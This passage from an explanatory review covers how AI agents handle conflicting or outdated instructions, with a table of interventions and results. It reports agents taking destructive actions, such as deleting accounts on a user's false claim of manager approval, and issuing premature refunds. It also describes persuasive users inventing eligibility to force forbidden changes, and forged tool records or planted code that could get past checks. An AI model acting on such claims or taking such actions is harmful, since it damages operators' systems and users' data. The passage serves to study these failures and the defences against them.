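| **Blocking refunds until earlier steps are done** | Trials with premature refunds from 9 of 30 to none | None reported for this rule | No premature refunds |
| **A sentence giving code priority** | Choices matching the code from 4.2% to 91.4% | None reported | None, as the file was always the outdated source |
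| **A short switching policy** | Turns without the working tools from 36% to zero | None, as tools failed but did not lie | None reported |
| **Training on altered environments** | Success from 11.1% to 29.5% | None reported | No loss on the original tasks |

The clearest evidence comes from checks outside the model. In Kang and colleagues' attack test, persuasive users invented reasons why they qualified for a forbidden change. A second model accepted these claims only if a tool result confirmed them, which probably explains why fewer attacks worked. The test covered only 20 airline tasks, and the users lied in conversation but didn't plant text in the tool results, so a forged booking record might still have gotten past the check.

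Limiting which tools an agent can use also helped. In another of Stettler and colleagues' scenarios, a user claimed that a manager had verbally approved the deletion of some accounts. Agents with every tool available carried out a destructive action in 23 of 60 trials. When the software blocked access to the administrator's tools, none did. Neither protection requires making the agent less willing to update its beliefs.

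The other results don't show whether agents got better at judging evidence. An agent that always trusted the newest information would have done well on Xu and Wu's projects, where the code was always up to date, and on Chen and colleagues' corrected problems. It would also have done well in Wang and colleagues' simulations if every observation was accurate.

The risk is probably greatest for the sentence about code, because it gives authority to anyone who can change the code. If an outside contributor adds several modules that skip a permission check that the instruction file requires, the agent has an explicit instruction to follow the code. A narrower sentence could give the code priority on matters like naming and logging but not on security or approvals, though Xu and Wu didn't test one. Ye's switching policy seems safer, since it only has the agent choose among tools that the operator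 has already provided.

Research on prompt injection has the opposite gap. The conflicting messages in OpenAI's instruction hierarchy training were all attacks, so the training included no honest reports that an instruction was out of date.
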